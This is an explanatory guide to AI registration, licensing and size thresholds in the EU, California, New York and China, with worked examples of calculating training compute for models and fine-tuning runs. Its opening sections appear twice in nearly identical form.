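# Registration, licensing and size thresholds for AI systems: how the rules differ between countries and apply to small operators

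## What registration, licensing and size thresholds require, and of whom

Governments use registration, licensing and size thresholds to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems and companies to supervise, and how closely. A threshold is a level above which a legal duty begins, measured for example in arithmetic operations used to train a model, users or revenue. Registration requires a company to give an authority specified information about itself or its system. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without the authority's permission, and few of the rules described here do that. The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act, which the European Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive AI law, in June 2024. California and New York enacted narrower laws in 2025 for developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models, and China runs a filing system for AI services.

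### Four kinds of duty

Two questions separate the mild duties from the strict ones. Can the authority refuse? And is the activity unlawful until the authority answers?

Disclosure rules require a company to publish information, or hand it over on request, while it carries on with its business. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains a typical example. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", follow it and publish it on its website. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

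*Article 49* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a system for one of the sensitive purposes on the Act's list to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. But the provider does not have to wait for a reply, and the article gives nobody the power to refuse.

New York's version is worded more like a licence. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) provides that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is not a licensing scheme, because the section doesn't let the state office reject a statement, so a developer meets the requirement simply by filing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the $500 million in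 revenue that brings a developer under the duty.

Before entering a high-risk system in the EU register, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's technical requirements. For most listed purposes the provider carries out the check itself. A provider of a listed biometric system may also need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database lists that certificate among the documents for registration. Because the assessor can withhold the certificate, this requirement can work rather like a licence for a maker of face-recognition software, even though the register itself is only a record.

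Filing with review is stricter than registration because the authority examines the filing and can hold the service back. China's system is the main example. The company submits its service for review, and a poor result stops or delays the launch, whether or not the statute explicitly bans the service until the review is over.

For a licence, the answer to both questions is yes, and the authority can also withdraw it later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The state laws that followed were less strict, and the federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release. The closest the United States has come to a licence is an export-control directive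 that, CSIS reports, the federal government issued on 12 June 2026. The directive blocked access by non-US citizens to two named models from the company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and contained no threshold.

### What sets a duty off

Laws on large models usually set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, including later stages where the law counts them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to the most capable class, while California and New York set the line at 10^26. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum a second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to reach the EU figure and 400 million years to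 reach the one in California and New York.

The thresholds are set in FLOP, the total number of operations the chips perform over the whole of training. CSIS mistakenly defines the term as operations "per second", which is a measure of a chip's speed. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the European Commission expects developers to do so before a large training run starts.

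Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. Their number is a cruder measure than compute, since a developer can train two models of the same size for very different lengths of time. In EU law it is one of several criteria for deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still belongs in the top class. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces these criteria. The two measures are connected. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the rough mark of a general-purpose AI model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, because training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute.

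Compute and parameters describe the model itself, however many people use it, while users, revenue and staff describe its reach or its owner. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, according to the copy of the same annex at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission considers that presumption, like the parameter count, when deciding whether a model belongs in the top class, but the presumption alone does not put a model there. California and New York use revenue thresholds as well as compute thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has $400 million in annual revenue is outside New York's filing duty, but would come under it with the same model if its revenue rose enough.

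Staff thresholds, by contrast, mostly lighten duties that already apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026 to add two size classes, both of which also have financial limits. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps are the next class, with up to 750. Firms in both classes may supply simplified technical documentation, but they still have to register.

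Rules based on a system's purpose apply regardless of size. The AI Act's Annex III names eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. A system for a listed use is in principle "high-risk" even if two people built it with little computing power. Even a system in a police station counts only if the annex lists its particular use. Running on a very large model does not make a holiday-planning chatbot high-risk. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

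None of these measures tracks danger very closely. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to decide what a policy is for before setting its threshold. What triggers a rule largely determines whom it covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models exceeded 10^26 operations and around fifteen more exceeded 10^25. A rule based on a list of purposes, by contrast, can cover any firm that sells hiring software.

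In the EU and the United States the triggers and duties combine as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Kind of duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems in Annex III | Purpose of use | Registration | In force from 2 December 2027 |
| EU: general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Disclosure | In force since 2 August 2025 |
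| EU: systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Disclosure, and notification to the Commission (a form of registration) | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| California (S.B. 53) | More than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure | Signed September 2025 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | More than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure and registration | In force from 1 January 2027 |
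| US federal government | A company's choice to take part | None; voluntary access before release | June 2026 |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which many older guides date to 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not cover the article on registration, but that article depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, so there seems to be little for anyone to register before then.

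### Roles, and why a small firm can hold several

The American state laws in the table apply only to developers of frontier models. The AI Act places duties on actors throughout the supply chain, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six categories of them, including importers and distributors.

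## What registration, licensing and size thresholds require, and of whom

Governments use registration, licensing and size thresholds to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems and companies to supervise, and how closely. A threshold is a number above which a legal duty begins, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the number of users or the amount of revenue. Registration requires a company to give an authority specified information about itself or its system. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without the authority's permission. In June 2024 the European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act, which the European Commission describes as the world's first comprehensive AI law. In 2025 California and New York enacted narrower laws for developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models. China runs a filing system for AI services, but very little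 in any of these regimes is licensing in the strict sense.

### Four kinds of duty

Two questions separate the mild duties from the strict ones. Can the authority refuse? And is the activity unlawful until the authority answers?

Disclosure rules require a company to publish information, or hand it over on request, while it carries on with its business. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains a typical example. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", follow it and publish it on its website. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

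*Article 49* of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a system for one of the sensitive purposes on the Act's list to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The provider does not have to wait for a reply, and the article gives nobody the power to refuse.

New York's version is worded more like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is not a licensing scheme, because filing alone makes the activity lawful and the section nowhere lets the state office reject a statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that brings a developer under the duty.

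Before registering a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's technical requirements. For most listed purposes, the provider carries out the check itself. A provider of a listed biometric system may also need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database lists that certificate among the documents for registration. Because the assessor can withhold the certificate, a maker of face-recognition software may need something like a licence before it can register, even though the register itself is only a record.

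Filing with review is stricter than registration because the authority examines the filing and can hold back the service. In China, the main example, a company submits its service for review, and a poor result stops or delays the launch, whether or not the statute explicitly bans the service until the review is over.

For a licence, the answer to both questions is yes, and the authority can also withdraw it later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The state laws that followed were less strict, and the federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release. The closest American equivalent to a licence was an export-control directive. CSIS reports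 that the federal government issued it on 12 June 2026, blocking access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which it covered by name, regardless of size.

### What sets a duty off

Laws on large models usually set their thresholds by training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, including later stages where the law counts them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class above 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation a second without stopping, they would need about 40 million years to reach the EU threshold and 400 million years to reach the one in California and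 New York.

FLOP thresholds refer to the total number of operations the chips perform over the whole of training. CSIS mistakenly defines the term as operations "per second", which measures how fast a chip runs. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the European Commission expects it to do so before a large training run starts.

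Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their number is a cruder measure than compute, since a developer can train two models of the same size for very different lengths of time. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the EU's legal criteria for deciding whether a model below the compute threshold still belongs in the top class, and the number of parameters is one of them. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as the rough mark of a general-purpose AI model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, because training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute.

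Compute and parameters describe the model however many people use it, while users, revenue and staff describe its reach or its owner. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, according to the copy of the same annex at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Neither that presumption nor the parameter count puts a model in the top class by itself, but the Commission considers both when it decides. California and New York use revenue as well as compute. New York's filing duty does not apply to a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has $400 million in annual revenue. It would apply to the same company and model if revenue rose enough.

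Staff thresholds, by contrast, mostly lighten duties that already apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, the next size class, which have up to 750. Both classes also have financial limits. Firms in either class may supply simplified technical documentation, but they still have to register.

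Rules based on a system's purpose apply regardless of size. The AI Act's Annex III names eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. A system for a listed use is in principle "high-risk" even if two people built it on a laptop, while a holiday-planning chatbot is not, even if it runs on the largest model in the world. The list is narrower than the area names suggest, since a system used in a police station falls under the annex only if its particular use is listed. The European Commission still cites an estimate, made when the Act was being drafted, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

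None of these measures tracks danger very closely. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to decide what a policy is for before choosing its number. The choice of trigger largely determines whom the rules cover. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models exceeded 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more exceeded 10^25. A list of purposes, by contrast, can cover any firm that sells hiring software.

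In the EU and the United States the triggers and duties combine as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Kind of duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems in Annex III | Purpose of use | Registration | In force from 2 December 2027 |
| EU: general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Disclosure | In force since 2 August 2025 |
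| EU: systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Disclosure, and notification to the Commission (a form of registration) | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| California (S.B. 53) | More than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure | Signed September 2025 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | More than 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure and registration | In force from 1 January 2027 |
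| US federal government | A company's choice to take part | None; voluntary access before release | June 2026 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which older guides date to 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Strictly, the postponement does not cover the article on registration. But that article depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which do not apply until December 2027, so there seems to be little for anyone to register before then.

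### Roles, and why a small firm can hold several

The California and New York laws apply only to developers of frontier models. The AI Act places duties on actors along the supply chain, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six categories of them, including importers and distributors. Small firms are mostly providers or deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's guidance adds a third role, the downstream modifier, who fine-tunes (trains further, usually on special data) or otherwise changes a model that another company trained.

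One actor can hold several roles at once, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out. A firm of six people might fine-tune a large company's model on old job applications and sell the result under its own name as a tool for ranking candidates. That makes the firm a downstream modifier of the model and, because ranking candidates is a listed use, the provider of a high-risk system. If it also uses the tool for its own hiring, it is a deployer too. It must register only because it is a provider, since private deployers have no such duty. A town council that buys the tool must register its use, and so must a contractor who runs the tool on the council's behalf.

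Fine-tuning alone rarely makes the firm responsible for the underlying model. The European Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which is far more than a six-person firm will use.

An association that builds a tool for itself and never sells it can be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for the builder's own use. The Act's definition of "downstream providers", those who build a model into a system of their own, contains no exception for simple interfaces to an unmodified model, and the European Commission gives a user interface as its example of what turns a model into a system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) nevertheless excludes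 such interfaces from the class. A firm that sells a chat window under its own brand is safer assuming that it is a provider.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a buyer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own brand on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified beforehand that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A small buyer who misses that condition in the terms of sale may take on the provider's duties without the documents needed to meet them.

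"Small operator" here means a firm, association, public body or individual with few staff and little money that builds on or uses AI. It is not a legal category. The AI Act uses "operator" for anyone in the supply chain, however large. Its size classes cover enterprises, so the status of a parish council or an informal online community is less clear.

"Governance agent" is not a legal category either. An AI agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it, for instance by sending instructions to other software. A governance agent helps govern an organisation or community, for example by casting votes for absent members, dividing a grants budget, or deciding whether a post broke the rules. The European Commission notes that the law does not define "AI agent" and that the ordinary rules for systems and models apply to agents. The July 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but in a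 list of codes that describe what outside assessors are competent to assess. There is therefore no separate register for agents that vote, and the duties that apply depend on what the vote decides.

### The questions an operator asks, in order

Whether a law applies depends first on location, but the location of the operator's head office does not settle the question. The EU's AI Act covers systems supplied or first used in the Union, so it applies to a firm in Nairobi that sells an admissions tool to a French university. According to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state.

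The operator next has to determine its role separately for each product and each use, since the six-person firm above would have three roles.

The next question is what the system is used for, and the answer usually determines what small operators in the EU must do. A provider may conclude that its system, though in a listed area, poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but the European Commission still requires the provider to register it. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but did not remove this requirement.

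Size thresholds matter to the fewest operators. An operator that trains no model of its own has no training run to measure against the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and its supplier does that calculation. The operator only has to count its own staff and turnover, which in the EU can qualify it for simpler paperwork and a lower cap on fines if they are low enough.

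## How to calculate a model's training compute, including after fine-tuning

An operator that fine-tunes a model has a training run to measure, though usually a tiny one, and the arithmetic takes a few minutes. One of the two standard methods calculates compute from the model's design and the amount of training data, and the other from the chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to use either method, or any other, if in the developer's best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

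### From parameters and training data

For most language models the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model processes text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

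Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 in California and New York.

The token figure in the formula is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats, so it can be far larger than the dataset. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer had only 61 billion tokens but trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size instead would give an answer 164 times too low. Likewise, a small firm that trains on its own documents three times uses three times the compute of a single pass.

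A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on more data. In another pair of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of subnetworks called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues therefore put only the active parameters into the formula. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them on any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24. Using the total parameter count would give 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well over the EU threshold.

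The approximation also leaves out most of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find that the approximation gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% lower than a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. However, only around 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and a developer that trained mostly on such texts would need the detailed count.

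### From chips and time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do in a second. For the H100, a common training chip from Nvidia, it is close to 10^15 with 16-bit numbers. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the developer has to look up the speed for the format it used. No further adjustment for format is needed, because the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

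Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is never close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

Eight chips that each manage an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly an H100 at 40% utilisation, do this much in a week:

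8 × 604,800 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

Cloud companies tend to bill in chip-hours, which the operator must first multiply by 3,600 to get chip-seconds. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator whose published description reports 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, its training compute is about 10^23 operations. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

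Utilisation is the least reliable input, because a developer that never measured it and picks a figure from the usual range could be out by a factor of three. Even so, the two methods agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues report that they typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 across 23 estimates, and cite earlier work in which they differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

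A factor of two is still much wider than the Commission's 30%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 30% either way gives a range from 4.4 to 8.2 × 10^24, all below the EU threshold. But a chip-based estimate twice as high as the first, 1.26 × 10^25, would be above it. Erben and colleagues suggest doing both calculations and taking the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. Here it would be 8.4 × 10^24, still below the threshold. A developer this close to a threshold would do better to find out why its two estimates differ.

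### The same sum for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is more training, so the formula does not change. If a firm fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, it adds:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/15,000 of the original compute. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and the ratio is 1 billion tokens to 15 trillion. A firm that doesn't know the model's size can still work out the fraction if it knows how many tokens the original developer used.

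Many small operators freeze the original parameters and train only a small add-on. This saves less arithmetic than one might expect, because the calculation still has to run through the whole model. Erben and colleagues count four operations for frozen parameters instead of six, which would reduce the total in the example to about 2.8 × 10^20.

The eight chips above would finish the full version in about 36 hours. If the firm rented them for a week and entered the whole week in the chip formula, it would get 1.9 × 10^21, more than four times the figure calculated from the tokens. The difference would come from time when the chips were idle or when the firm used them for tests and abandoned trial runs. The firm need not count the compute for those tests and runs.

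### What counts

The examples so far cover a single training run. Developers of large models do much more than that, and the AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of compute. The European Commission's general rule is that a developer should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models outside the systemic-risk class, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer may therefore need two totals for one model, the wider one to check whether it exceeds 10^25 and the narrower one for everything else.

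Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, makes the largest difference between them. If the data is not publicly accessible, the cumulative total includes the compute used to generate it, including any text the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10, and must count the compute for all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about two operations per parameter, while training on a token takes about six. If the same model does both, a developer that keeps one token in ten uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training.

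The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count toward the total, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that the measure doesn't distinguish between companies that generate data themselves and companies that acquire it elsewhere. The Commission's rule instead depends on whether the data is public, so a developer that buys private synthetic data presumably also needs the seller's compute figures.

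When a developer merges models by combining their parameters, the European Commission includes the compute that went into the components. Joining two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would give 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, even without further training. For two fine-tuned versions of the same model, Erben and colleagues would count the shared original once and add only the fine-tuning, which seems the sensible reading. They are less consistent about separately trained models. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP were joined into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest, but their annex adds the components together.

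Reinforcement learning counts towards training compute because it updates the model's parameters, although the Commission's annex on compute does not mention it. In this kind of training, a model practises on tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. The amounts of compute are no longer trivial. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. With the same proportions, a developer whose main run used 8.5 × 10^24 would finish at 1.06 × 10^25, crossing the EU threshold after the main run.

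The European Commission also lists what a developer may leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations of the model
- research that helped only through the lessons people learned from it
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger model from which the developer distilled this one
- calculations that the chips repeat in order to save memory

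The chip method cannot separate excluded work from the rest, so a developer that relies on it will tend to overstate its training compute unless it runs the excluded work on separate machines.

California and New York have much shorter definitions. Both count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, and California's S.B. 53 expressly adds reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and another 2 × 10^25 on later training is therefore over the 10^26 threshold. Neither definition includes a formula or a margin of error, and a developer near the threshold has to decide for itself how to treat synthetic data.

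The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, dated 18 July 2025, do not seem to have changed since they came out. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on these models to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, as if there were a new edition, but these dates are probably mistakes. The test it describes is the old one, and in late August 2026 the Commission was still offering the same documents for download. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines as technology and the market develop, and it can also adjust the 10^25 threshold without new legislation.

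### The 10^23 mark for general-purpose models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no compute threshold in that definition. To spare developers an open-ended assessment, the European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 floating-point operations as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The indicator applies only to models that can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

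The draft for public consultation set the figure ten times lower, at 10^22, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models the draft was based on were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech can meet it, because it produces text and may have been trained with 10^24 FLOP, but it does one narrow job and is not general-purpose. A chess program trained with the same compute does not meet the indicator, because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Such exceptions will probably become more common as training methods become more efficient.

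This is the only compute threshold that a small operator might reach by training a model from scratch. The eight chips in the earlier example would reach it in about a year.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission uses the limit of a third of the original compute to indicate whether a downstream modifier has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It chose a fraction over a fixed number because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so those modifying large models would reach a fixed limit with less data.

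A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning run of 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP is one five-thousandth of that limit. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

A firm that cannot be expected to know the original model's compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a fallback limit. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fallback in effect assumes that the original used the minimum compute for its class, so it is almost always stricter than the usual limit. For the example model, which is below 10^25, the limit drops by a factor of 63. The fine-tuning run is still well within the lower limit, at about an eightieth of it.

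The table below lists these quantities in order, with the time that eight chips at the same effective speed would need for each.

| Quantity | FLOP | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 36 hours |
| One-third rule, fallback for an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| EU indicator for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1 year |
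| One-third rule for the 70-billion-parameter model | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21 years |
| One-third rule, fallback for a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 years |
| Original training of the 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 62 years |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 99 years |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | 990 years |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the rule almost as a safe harbour, with modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the guidelines, that fraction is only an indicator, and the real test is whether the model changed significantly. DLA Piper sees a problem with this because it has come across institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities, with modest data and far less than a third of the original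 compute. Under the guidelines' wording, such an institution could already be a provider. This is hardly a concern for a firm that teaches a model its house style, but it matters more for one that gives a model a powerful new ability.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Firms usually lack only the original model's training compute. They can estimate it with the first formula if the developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens, or with the second if it has published the number of chip-hours. In either case, they have no reason to use the fallback. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model through the supplier's online service may know neither the original compute nor the compute used for fine-tuning. It is also less clear who is modifying the model in this case. The European Commission suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor, and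 the supplier of such a service normally keeps that control.

The one-third rule applies to "the modification", in the singular, and includes no instruction on whether a firm that updates its model every month should add the updates together. Twelve runs like the one in the example would use about 5 × 10^21 FLOP a year. At that rate, the combined total would take more than 400 years to reach a third of the original compute, but less than seven to pass the fallback limit. It is also unclear which model counts as the "original" when one firm fine-tunes a version that another firm has already fine-tuned. Keeping a running total from the first run would at least give an operator an answer under either reading.

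The rules are clearer for the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run, including after release, as part of the same model's life. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the EU threshold through later updates.

The most awkward case is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". DLA Piper says the calculation for the student must include the compute used to train the teacher, but the Commission's annex excludes it. DLA Piper may have meant developers that distil their own models, since the teacher and student could then count as one model under the broad rule just described. That reasoning would not apply to a student trained by another developer.

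Suppose a firm trains an 8-billion-parameter student model on 1 trillion tokens generated by the 70-billion-parameter teacher. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the tokens takes another 1.4 × 10^23. Under the narrow measure, which applies outside the systemic-risk class, probably only the first figure counts. The student would then fall below the 10^23 indicator, and the calculation would also leave out the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the teacher.

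### Who checks the figures

Developers calculate training compute themselves, and the authorities largely have to trust their figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rules, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and the voluntary British arrangements, and found that all of them relied on developers' figures and none had an independent technical means of checking them. California and New York, which the comparison does not cover, also leave the calculation to the developer.

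Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also demand documents. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers only when these fail.

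The easiest check is to ask a developer for both calculations and see whether they match. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That would catch a large misstatement, but a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold and within the normal disagreement between the two methods. Erben and colleagues also concede that a developer willing to invent one set of figures can invent two that agree.

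An authority could also estimate a model's training compute from its test results, and look more closely at any model that performs too well for its reported total. But a model from an honest developer with a better training method would show the same mismatch.

Cloud companies hold more reliable evidence, because they bill customers for chip-hours. Ansari rates these billing records as usable today, though they miss any company that owns its chips and any training run spread over several suppliers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which is a further problem for the EU. The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had it.

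## Registering systems and notifying models in the European Union

In the EU, registering an AI system and notifying the European Commission of a model are separate procedures, with different supervisors and starting dates. Whether a developer must notify the Commission depends on the total compute used to train the model. Most operators never need to calculate that total, because they only supply or use AI systems. Whether they must enter a system in the EU database depends on its purpose. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model normally deals only with registration.

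### Classifying the system

An operator should first check its system against the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits, because registering a prohibited system does not make it lawful. According to the European Commission, these practices include social scoring, inferring the emotions of employees or pupils (except for medical or safety reasons), and scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases.

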